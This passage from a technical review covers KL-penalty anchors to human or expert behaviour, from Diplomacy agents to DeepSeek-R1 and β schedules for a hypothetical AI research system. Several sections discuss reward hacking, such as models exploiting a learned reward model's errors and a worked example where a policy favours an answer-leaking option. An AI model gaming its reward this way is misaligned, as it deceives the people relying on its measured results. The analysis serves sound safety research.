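The short list could easily omit a good action. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, only two combinations of orders let Austria dislodge a French unit, and random sampling would find one about once in a million tries. DORA instead takes actions that already look good and randomly changes the orders of a few neighbouring units. If one of these variants does better against the current equilibrium, DORA adds it to the list. This worked better than sampling from all legal actions.

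In a two-player version of the game, DORA became superhuman. The seven-player results depended on who else was playing:

- When one agent based on human data played with six copies of DORA, it did extremely poorly.
- When one copy of DORA played with six agents based on human data, DORA underperformed.

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that seven-player Diplomacy has more than one equilibrium, and that self-play can settle on one that is incompatible with how people play. Similarly, driving on the left or on the right works well if everyone does it. DORA's success in the two-player version, which has the same map and rules, suggests that the number of possible orders was not the main obstacle.

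### piKL: varying closeness to human play

Jacob and colleagues kept the human policy as an anchor while searching for better moves. Their method, piKL, gives each player the anchored objective, with the human policy as the reference and λ, the weight on the KL penalty, in place of β. Unlike the penalties described so far for reinforcement learning, this one applies when the program chooses a move, and the networks don't change. In Diplomacy, piKL works as follows:

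1. An imitation network suggests up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. The algorithm repeatedly simulates the current turn, with every player choosing from their list.
3. It updates each action's average value against the other players' choices. Each player's probabilities then move towards the anchored optimum, with these averages as the rewards.
4. The final policy is the average over all the repetitions.

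That optimum shifts as the other players adapt. Because piKL also anchors those players, it plans against opponents who behave somewhat like people.

Suppose one action raises a player's expected score by 0.01 more than an alternative, on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchored optimum makes that action only about 1.1 times as likely relative to the alternative at λ = 0.1, but about 22,000 times as likely at λ = 0.001.

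Jacob and colleagues measured strength in 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy, and measured human prediction on 226 human games:

| λ | Playing strength | Prediction of human moves |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (imitation only) | Weak | High |
| 0.1 | 1.4 times the imitation policy's score | About the same as imitation |
| 0.001 | About 5% above search with no anchor | About 6% above search with no anchor |
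| 0 (no anchor) | High | Low |

At λ = 0.1, the search made the policy much stronger with almost no loss of resemblance to people. When agents from a varied pool played together, piKL with a weak anchor (λ = 0.001) scored 32.9%, and a similar search without an anchor scored 31.3%. That gap could be chance, but there was no sign that the weak anchor did any harm. An action outside the 30 suggestions cannot be chosen at any λ, so the search could not find a move that people almost never consider.

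In the same paper, Jacob and colleagues found that pure imitation isn't always the best way to predict experts. They added tree search to imitation networks for chess and Go and varied c, which sets how strongly the search follows the network. For chess players rated about 1900, the network alone predicted 53.2% of moves. Adding search raised this to 54.3% with c = 2 but lowered it to 52.4% with c = 0.5. With many settings, search also won most of its games against the network alone.

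The likely reason is that strong players calculate ahead, and a network trained only on their moves doesn't fully reproduce that calculation. The best c was 5 for players rated around 1100 and 2 for those around 1900, so a weaker anchor was better for predicting the moves of stronger players. Imitating researchers may have a similar weakness, because a record of their choices omits most of the reasoning behind them.

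### Diplodocus and the tournament against people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) combined self-play with a piKL anchor. Its system, Diplodocus, generates training games with anchored search, so reinforcement learning improves its play while keeping it close to human conventions. Diplodocus also draws λ from a range of values, because players differ in how closely they resemble the imitation policy.

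Two versions of Diplodocus entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, who ranged from beginners to experts. Both scored higher on average than every other participant who played more than two games. They ranked first and third by Elo rating.

DORA and Diplodocus both learned through self-play, but only Diplodocus was anchored to human play, which is the most important difference between them for this question. They also differ in other ways, so the tournament doesn't show how much of Diplodocus's success came from the anchor. Still, the tournament and DORA's poor results among human-derived agents are together good evidence that an anchor helps when a system must work with people.

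The reference policy has to stay fixed when human conventions matter. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. It trained its policies over repeated rounds but always used the original imitation policy as the reference, to keep them from drifting from human conventions. A reference updated each round, as in AlphaGo Zero's loop, would have allowed that drift.

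### Which conditions research shares

The games differ from research in ways that affect how useful an anchor is:

| | Go | StarCraft | Diplomacy | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another attempt | Low | Low | Low | Often high |
| Score | Exact | Exact | Exact | Noisy, sometimes wrong |
| Options per decision | About 250 | About 10²⁶ | Often over 10²⁰ | No fixed limit |
| Depends on others' conventions | Very little | Somewhat | Heavily | Partly |

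AlphaGo Zero could do without human data partly because playing another game took far fewer resources than a typical research experiment. It could also look ahead exactly, because the rules of Go determine the position after every move. A lab can't know the result of an experiment without running it, so a search over research plans has to rely on predicted results, which may be overestimates, as in offline learning. Work such as making a program run faster is closer to Go, since each test may take only seconds.

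Exact scores also made it safe to train AlphaGo Zero to maximize its reward without constraint, which would not be safe with research metrics. The games therefore provide no evidence about whether an anchor prevents a system from gaming its metric, and AlphaGo Zero's success is a poor argument for removing the anchor from a research system.

Research is more like StarCraft in the size of its search space. A new network design may need a different learning rate and different data before it beats the old one, just as aircraft in StarCraft need different tactics. If a system tries the design with the old settings, it will probably get a worse result and abandon the idea. An anchor to experts who have made such designs work can prevent this, but if no expert has tried the design, the anchor makes the system even less likely to persist.

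Researchers' conventions don't affect whether a change reduces a model's error, but they do affect whether other researchers can understand, check and use the work. This is a reason to use a strong anchor for how a system documents and shares its work and a weaker one for which experiments it runs. If the reward is citations, however, even the choice of problem depends on other people, and a system that ignored their conventions could fail as DORA did.

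## Experiments in reasoning models: whether demonstrations help or limit later learning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Programs can check answers to many mathematics and coding problems in seconds, so researchers can train copies of one model with different amounts of imitation, then compare how well they perform after reinforcement learning. The demonstrations are worked solutions from people or a stronger "teacher" model.

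The results mostly favour a modest amount of varied imitation. A model that almost never succeeds needs some demonstrations before it can learn from rewards, but a model that imitates for too long gains less from reinforcement learning afterwards.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: training without worked solutions

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known attempt to skip demonstrations in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They used GRPO to train R1-Zero from a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model separated its reasoning from that answer, but not on how it reasoned.

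The model's average score on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches.

Guo and colleagues worried that human patterns of reasoning would limit exploration, and they also give a more specific reason for skipping imitation in their supplement. People's written solutions often leave out reflection and verification, so a model that imitates them does not learn those steps.

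R1-Zero was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. It was also weak at writing and general questions. To fix this, the team built R1, which began with a small "cold start" set of demonstrations:

1. They collected thousands of problems and sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each.
2. They kept solutions with correct answers and a readable format.
3. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style.
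4. A language model rewrote more solutions in the same style, and people checked the results.

The cold start therefore consisted largely of reasoning that R1-Zero had found through reinforcement learning, reworded to sound human. Guo and colleagues describe the motive as mainly "product-driven". R1 provides little evidence about imitating human experts, though it is often cited to show that human demonstrations help.

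Reinforcement learning followed the cold start, then fine-tuning on about 800,000 further examples, then a last round of reinforcement learning. The table shows scores in percent.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after cold start | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
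| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The final R1 was much better than R1-Zero at coding and following instructions, and slightly better on AIME, but it remained behind R1-Zero on the other mathematics test and on science. This looks like lasting harm from the demonstrations, but the models' training also differed in other ways. For example, R1's reinforcement learning rewarded it for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance in a separate test. Guo and colleagues attribute the initial drop in reasoning to the small size of the cold-start set.

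### How demonstrations make rewards reachable

If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem, as *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) explains. With groups of 16, this nearly always happens when the model solves a problem only 0.1% of the time. If a few demonstrations raise its success rate to 5%, 56% of groups will include a correct answer. The demonstrations only need to produce occasional correct answers, which reinforcement learning can then make more frequent.

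In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game without first training it on demonstrations, and every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the scoring program could not extract an answer. A short period of imitation fixed the format and made learning possible.

Small models had similar trouble at DeepSeek. Guo and colleagues first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which began to repeat themselves as their answers lengthened and made no meaningful progress on AIME. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but a model of the same size reached 72.6% by imitating the 800,000 examples from R1's training. For the weaker model, copying a stronger reasoner worked far better than reinforcement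 learning, but a lab at the frontier of research may have no stronger reasoner to copy.

*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that process both images and text. Imitation worked better for weaker models, and reinforcement learning worked better for stronger ones. Imitation on 2,000 examples matched reinforcement learning on 20,000.

The contrast was even larger in a pilot experiment in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). A 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.311 before training, 0.314 after 15 steps of GRPO, and 0.785 after one pass through the demonstrations. But 15 steps is very few compared with the 10,400 used to train R1-Zero. The pilot shows that a model can learn a task quickly from demonstrations, but not that reinforcement learning would have failed with more steps.

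### What "no demonstrations" leaves in place

R1-Zero's final training used no worked solutions, but its base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this pretraining enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

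They also tested whether the gains from reinforcement learning depended on the model having been trained on the output of earlier reasoning models. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first such model. With reinforcement learning it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version trained to follow instructions. Copying from reasoning models therefore can't explain the gain, but the model had still learned from human mathematics. None of these experiments started without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero did when it began from random play.

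Likewise, a research system trained on the research literature would learn expert opinion even without fine-tuning on expert choices, so it might share many of the experts' blind spots.

### When imitation goes too far

Chu and colleagues also tested how well each kind of training carries over to changed rules. In their card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". Starting from the same briefly fine-tuned model, they spent equal computing on further imitation or on reinforcement learning:

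| Test with changed rules | Starting model | More reinforcement learning | More imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The harm from imitation is much clearer than the benefit of reinforcement learning. In the text card game, the benefit also depended on how many times the model could see feedback and try again. The model gained about 6 points on the changed rules with ten rounds of feedback and about 0.5 with one.

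When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model that had imitated demonstrations for too long, the model kept applying the rule from training and did not recover its performance on the changed rules. A research system could fail in the same way if it learned from experts who all worked under one set of conditions, such as a single model size.

However, these demonstrations all followed one rule, so the experiment may show the danger of narrow examples more than of imitation itself. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which imitation with varied prompts generalized better than reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to narrow the gap between the two methods by filtering the demonstrations.

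### Why a good imitation score can mislead

Developers often choose the model that scores best after imitation and then apply reinforcement learning to it. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They varied how many examples they used, how they selected them and how many passes each model made through them, then measured performance on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

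For a Llama model, the score after imitation explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Several choices that raised the first score did not raise the second:

- Eight passes through the same examples gave a better score after imitation than two passes, but a clearly worse one after reinforcement learning.
- The shortest solutions raised the imitation score faster than randomly chosen ones, but led to a significantly lower final score.
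- For the model Qwen3-4B, repeated passes greatly improved the imitation score and made the final result worse.

Some repetition did help. In most experiments, two passes through half the examples worked better than one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

The first score can be misleading. Suppose model X always solves the same 60% of the problems and never the rest, while model Y solves each problem 40% of the time. X has the better score, but all its answers to a given problem earn the same reward, so GRPO can't improve it. Y gets a mix of right and wrong answers on every problem, so it could in principle learn to solve them all.

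Kang and colleagues therefore measured pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. X would score 60% on this measure and Y almost 100%. When they ranked sets of demonstrations by pass@64, the correlation with the final ranking was 0.94 for one model and 0.98 for another. Ranking by the ordinary score gave correlations of 0.69 and 0.70.

Measuring pass@64 for research proposals would take dozens of experiments per decision, more than most labs could run. Kang and colleagues' other warning sign is how poorly the model predicts demonstrations kept out of its training. They found that worse predictions went with smaller gains from reinforcement learning. A lab could measure this on held-out expert choices without running any experiments, but the measure works only for comparing models trained on the same kind of data.

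### The amount, source and variety of demonstrations

A few examples may be enough to improve scores. The survey cites a study in which ten demonstrations with corrupted content still improved reasoning substantially, which suggests that the model was learning a format. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that better reasoning takes more. It varied the number of expert solutions before reinforcement learning and then measured how much the written reasoning affected the answer, and whether a separate verifier could follow it. These are approximate scores at the end of training, with higher being better:

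| Expert solutions | Effect of reasoning on answer | Verifier can follow reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Without demonstrations, both measures fell during training. This matters for a system that recommends experiments, because a lab will want to check the system's reasoning before paying for a run. Most of the improvement came from the first 64 examples, which a small group of researchers could write.

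Variety also matters. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office and search tasks, says that broad coverage gave more consistent gains than adding more examples from a narrow source. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments on artificial reasoning problems, reinforcement learning generalized to unfamiliar problems when models had first learned separate basic skills from demonstrations, but not when they had imitated complete solutions. For research, examples of individual skills, such as reading a noisy result or designing a control, might therefore be more useful than complete project histories, though these studies did not test that.

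However, too much variety can make imitation harder. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that when a problem has many valid solutions, an imitator with limited data struggles to tell which to follow. In the worst case, its shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Research has many valid approaches, so pure imitation will probably need a lot of data.

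*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* proposes keeping a few demonstrations in training and gradually reducing their weight, which resembles lowering β as results come in. However, the survey reports that some apparent improvements over the simple sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning came from bugs in the training software, and that the simple sequence did best once these were fixed. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning works better when it starts from an early stage of imitation than from a late one.

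### Models that write their own demonstrations

Expert iteration produces demonstrations without human experts. In games, a tree search finds better moves for the network to imitate. A language model can instead sample several solutions and be trained on the ones with correct answers.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with a 6-billion-parameter model and about ten worked examples. In each round the model tried to answer every training question, and they fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The model scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times as large.

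The loop eventually stopped solving new problems because the model learned nothing from failed attempts. Zelikman and colleagues then showed the model the correct answer, asked it to justify that answer, and added the justification to the training data without the hint, which sped up learning. But in early tests for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that this method produced many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. Applying it to research would mean showing a model an experiment's result and asking why someone should have predicted it, which invites hindsight bias.

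Singh and colleagues' method, ReST-EM, draws many random samples per problem instead of STaR's single best guess. On competition mathematics and coding, models trained on their own correct solutions improved much more than models trained on human-written ones. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, perhaps because the model overfit a small set of problems.

In theory, each round multiplies an option's probability by its chance of success, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example of the three research directions, experts choose the best direction, C, 1% of the time. If the directions' average rewards are treated as chances of success, perfect learning raises C's probability to 4% after one round, then to 14%, 39% and 71% over the next three. The loop can therefore overcome experts' neglect of a good direction, provided that the early rounds include enough samples to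 find it.

Both methods retrain the original model in every round, using the newest solutions. Singh and colleagues found that this worked about as well on the task as continuing from the previous round's model, and much better on other tasks. Restarting thus protects general abilities without a KL penalty. It doesn't prevent every side effect, though. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right, which is a serious problem for a system that must decide which experiments to fund.

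In these loops, imitation also overlaps with reinforcement learning. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that fine-tuning a model on its own successes updates it in the same direction as a basic form of reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 and 0. Failures earn 0, so they contribute nothing to the update.

### Whether human data imposes a ceiling

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important fields. They say that human data in mathematics, coding and science is close to its limit as a source of improvement and, by definition, does not contain new discoveries. In their example, a system trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might have approached physics in Newtonian terms, and only interaction with the world could have corrected it. Silver similarly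 said in a talk reported by Physics World that supplying existing human knowledge does not explain how AI can learn to solve problems for itself.

R1-Zero and ReST-EM support part of this argument, since both improved greatly without imitating human solutions during that training. But AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's main examples, used both sources. It started from about 100,000 human proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The human proofs were about 0.1% of the total and evidently did not stop it from improving.

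*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that any limit on imitation comes from the examples and is not inherent to the method, because the same method can use human answers, the results of a search or a model's own successes. The paper accepts that a model has no direct way to discover behaviour that is missing from both its demonstrations and the process that generated them.

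A direct test of the ceiling would be to train two copies of a model, one with expert demonstrations and one without, until neither improved. The comparison of R1 with R1-Zero comes close, but R1's cold-start data was not expert work, and its later training also differed from R1-Zero's. The results from Chu and colleagues and from Kang and colleagues show that heavy imitation can limit what a fixed amount of reinforcement learning achieves, but they don't show that light imitation does.

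Silver and Sutton use the phrase "impenetrable ceiling" only for systems whose reward comes from people judging an action before they see its consequences. Such a system can't learn a strategy that its judges undervalue, however long it trains. The objection applies directly to rewards for agreeing with experts, such as the one Gong and colleagues used, but much less to a system that starts from expert choices and is then rewarded for measured results.

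Training on measured results requires those results to be reliable. Guo and colleagues used pure reinforcement learning only where rules could check the answer. For R1's general helpfulness, they used a learned model of preferences as the reward, but only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer training with it led R1 to exploit its errors.

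## Experiments that vary the strength of the anchor

In experiments on mathematics with automatically checked answers, language models have mostly scored better with a weaker anchor. A small penalty for moving away from the anchor still helps in some long training runs, in runs that learn from outdated samples, and when the reward is unreliable. The anchor in these experiments was not a model of expert research choices, so the results show the effect of changing β but not which value is right for research.

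### Fixed, adaptive and decaying penalties

The simplest scheme keeps β constant throughout training. Published values for reasoning models range from 0.0001 to 0.04, and researchers have tested values up to 1.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize articles. They reduced the reward for each answer as follows:

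reward − β × ln(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the reference)

Averaged over the policy's answers, this is the anchored objective. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β to hold the policy there:

error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

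new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 8 nats and the policy has moved 16 nats, the error is 1. The limit cuts it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate, β takes 35 updates to double.

A controller this slow can react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes runs with an adaptive β that started at 0.05. Partway through, the reward began to fall because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) also used adaptive control, and discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20. The team had found that larger values were associated with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

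A decaying schedule lowers β by a rule chosen in advance. The PAC-Bayes argument suggests β = β₁/√n after n experiments, where β₁ is the starting value. Unlike the controller, the schedule does not depend on how far the policy has moved. Experiments with language models provide little direct evidence about this schedule, but replacing the reference during training has a similar effect.

### Moving the reference

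Guo and colleagues kept R1-Zero's settings for R1's first round of reinforcement learning, with a β of 0.001 and a new reference every 400 steps. They explain in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that replacing the reference balances exploration against stability.

R1-Zero's 10,400 steps contained 26 such periods. In theory, if training reached the best policy in every period, the result would be the same as training with a single anchor to the original model and a β of 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. Real training probably fell short of the best policy, but the original model clearly constrained the policy very little by the end.

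*Scaling Up RL* (2025), from the NVIDIA team that developed a related method called ProRL, used a β of 0.0001 and replaced the reference when test scores fell or stopped improving. The team had found that the KL term could come to dominate training, making updates smaller and smaller. When they extended their first run without replacing the reference, its coding score dropped sharply. After a reset with the same settings, scores kept improving. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's stored state, and several later resets coincided with new training data or changes to the reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much the new reference helped.

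A moving average replaces the reference gradually. After each update, the developer sets

reference weights = η × old reference weights + (1 − η) × policy weights

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) borrows an idea from deep Q-learning and uses an exponential moving average of the policy as the reference. If each update keeps 99% of the old reference (η = 0.99), the reference trails a steadily moving policy by about 100 updates. The gap then stops growing, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it ends up from the start.

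With either method, once a research system's reference model has learned to game the metric, the anchor no longer discourages the system from doing so.

### What a given β means

A given β is a weaker anchor when rewards are larger. GRPO changes the scale of the reward from problem to problem because it divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 if half the answers are correct and 0.24 if only one in 16 is. The anchor is therefore about half as strong on the harder problem, relative to the original rewards.

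The anchor's strength can also depend on the length of the answer. A shift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a 10,000-token answer. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a paper on a model for catalyst research, averages the penalty over the answer's tokens instead of adding it up. If a developer does this without also dividing the reward term by length, the anchor on a 10,000-token answer becomes 10,000 times weaker. The usual GRPO formula divides both terms by length, so their balance stays the same. PPO, an older method, adds up the penalty over the tokens. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this may discourage long reasoning.

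The text of a proposal can also change without any change in the research it proposes. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* separates the two with an identity:

KL of the full text = KL of the choices + average KL of the wording within each choice

Suppose a policy rewrites every proposal in a new style but proposes the same experiments as often as before. If the new style adds 20 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, the penalty is large even though the policy's research judgment hasn't changed. A lab that wants to anchor only the judgment should classify proposals by the experiment they describe and measure the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over those classes.

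### How developers estimate the KL

Nobody can add up the KL over every possible answer, so developers estimate it from samples. Let u be the natural logarithm of a sampled token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists three common estimators:

- K1 = u
- K2 = u²/2
- K3 = exp(−u) − 1 + u

If a reference gives option A 90% and option B 10%, and a policy gives each 50%, the true KL is 0.51 nats. K1 is −0.59 when the policy samples A and 1.61 when it samples B, while K3 is 0.21 and 0.81. K1 and K3 both average 0.51, but K2 averages 0.73. K3 is popular because it varies less between samples and is never negative.

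However, an estimate that is correct on average doesn't guarantee that the penalty changes the policy correctly. Shah and colleagues compared K1 and K3 in two setups, one that subtracts the estimate from the reward and one that adds it to the loss, the quantity that training directly minimizes.

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct pull towards the reference, stable | No pull on average, often unstable |
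| K3 | Incorrect pull, training collapsed | Pull of a reversed KL, stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds only noise on average, because probabilities must sum to 1 and so its upward and downward pushes cancel. A developer who did this could report a β of 1 and have no working anchor.

GRPO normally uses K3 in the loss. At a β of 0.05, Shah and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with K1 in the reward instead, by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside its training. A Llama model gained 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

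Using K2 in the loss gives the correct gradient for a single choice. K2 is u²/2, where u is the log of the ratio of the model's probability to the anchor's, and its derivative is u times the derivative of u. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites two works that recommend K2 over K3 for this reason. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps K3 but multiplies it by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. Shah and colleagues note that this kind of weighting gives a correct gradient for each token.

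### The direction of the divergence

The reversed KL averages over the reference's choices instead of the policy's, so it mainly penalizes neglecting what the reference favours, as in AlphaGo's search. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) analyses both directions. For the reversed one, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the best policy:

q(x) = β p(x) / (c − r(x))

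Here c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Applying this to the three research directions, and then adding option D, which leaks the answers, gives these results at β = 0.2:

| Penalty | A | B | C (blind spot) | D (gamed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL, without D | 33.5% | 35.9% | 30.5% | – |
| Reversed KL, without D | 14.9% | 11.1% | 74.0% | – |
| Usual KL, with D | 33.4% | 35.8% | 30.4% | 0.5% |
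| Reversed KL, with D | 6.7% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 88.5% |

The reversed KL lets the policy adopt the experts' blind spot while keeping some probability on the other two directions. But it barely protects against gaming, even though experts choose D only one time in a million. If research training behaves like this example, GRPO's usual anchor protects much less than one would expect from its formula. However, a policy would still have to sample D by chance before training could reinforce it.

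Penalties in the usual direction have the opposite weakness. *ARMOR* (2026) found that they forced a trade-off between stability and improvement. A model could settle on a few shortcuts and drop other useful ways of reasoning, yet incur only a small penalty if the reference sometimes used those shortcuts.

### Scores at different values of β

Shah and colleagues trained their models on competition mathematics with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. In the two stable configurations, lower values gave higher mathematics scores. For the Qwen model, a larger β also lowered scores on the unfamiliar science questions. But even their weakest anchor had a β 50 times that of R1-Zero.

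*Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared smaller values:

| Test | β = 0.001 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 56.3 | 53.9 |
| Answering questions about images | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| Locating objects | 31.4 | 30.7 |
| Knowledge | 57.2 | 57.8 |

The differences were small, but training with the stronger anchor was also less stable. For about 200 steps, the model wrote very long and often nonsensical answers.

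A strong anchor can also fail to help a model work with the model it is anchored to. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a "senior" model to work with a frozen "junior" copy of its earlier self, and compared this with ordinary GRPO plus a KL penalty towards the junior. With the penalty at β = 0.001, the senior kept its ability, but the two models worked together no better than with no penalty. At β = 0.1, the junior could predict the senior's text more easily, but the senior's own score fell by over five percentage points and accuracy on shared answers was the lowest of all the methods.

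The penalty can make training look more efficient without improving true reward. In tests with 8-billion-parameter models, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that a stronger penalty (a larger β) let the policy reach the same training reward at a smaller KL divergence. Gao and colleagues had earlier seen the same effect on proxy scores but found no measurable gain in true reward.

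### Stability, variety and forgetting

Large training systems often generate answers with one version of a model while they update a newer one, so the newer model learns from outdated samples. Shah and colleagues trained on samples up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a KL penalty, but a β of 0.005 kept it stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. They also report that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between training with and without KL. A research system would often face the same delay, because experiments may finish long after the model that proposed them has changed.

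A small penalty can also slow the loss of variety. In *Scaling Up RL*, the randomness of the model's output fell sharply early in training without a penalty, and a β of 0.0001 reduced this fall. Raising only the upper clipping limit, as *DAPO* does, lets unlikely choices gain more probability. This also reduced the fall, so an anchor is not the only way to preserve variety.

The benefit is greater when the reward is weak. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for signals such as their own confidence, without checking whether the code worked. A β of 0.005 slowed the growth of unjustified certainty but only moderately reduced collapse. *UpSkill* (2026) rewarded models for varied answers to mathematics problems, whether or not they were correct. In one model, this raised pass@k from 86.0% to 91.2% with no penalty and to 90.0% with a β of 1. The penalty removed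 most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy, which reached 55.0% instead of 61.6%, but it prevented another model from collapsing.

Anchors are less useful for keeping what a model learns during reinforcement learning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tested β at 0.001 and 0.01 on mathematics and coding. In coding, the starting model could solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts, and the stronger anchor preserved most of that ability but sharply limited improvement. In mathematics, where the model had more to discover, both anchors limited improvement and still allowed more lasting losses than a method that replayed the model's successful answers. An anchor to expert researchers may therefore preserve familiar methods, but it won't protect a new discovery, so the lab should keep its successful unorthodox projects in the training data.

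The anchor's effect also depends on the prompts used to measure it. *RL Forgets!* (2026) notes that GRPO measures KL only on the current task, so it protects older skills only if the old and new data are similar. A system anchored on research proposals about language models could still lose its judgment about chemistry. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a narrower anchor that preserves the model's mix of correct answers but not its mistakes. In its experiments, changes in that mix contributed more to forgetting than a proportional fall in the share of correct answers.

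### Why mathematics teams dropped the anchor

*DAPO* briefly justifies removing the KL term by saying that a model that learns long reasoning can move far from its starting point, so the restriction isn't necessary. This explains why a penalty might get in the way, but the paper doesn't test the removal separately. Its table of improvements shows the AIME score rising from 30 with ordinary GRPO to 50 with the full system as five other changes are added. *UloRL* (2025) followed *DAPO* in removing the term.

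Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give a fuller argument for leaving the KL penalty out of their method, Dr. GRPO. A learned reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so the penalty is needed to keep the policy close to them. They argue that it isn't needed when a rule checks the final answer, because the rule stays accurate however much the policy changes. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation the reference model needs, and might improve performance. They set β to zero throughout, so they didn't measure the effect either.

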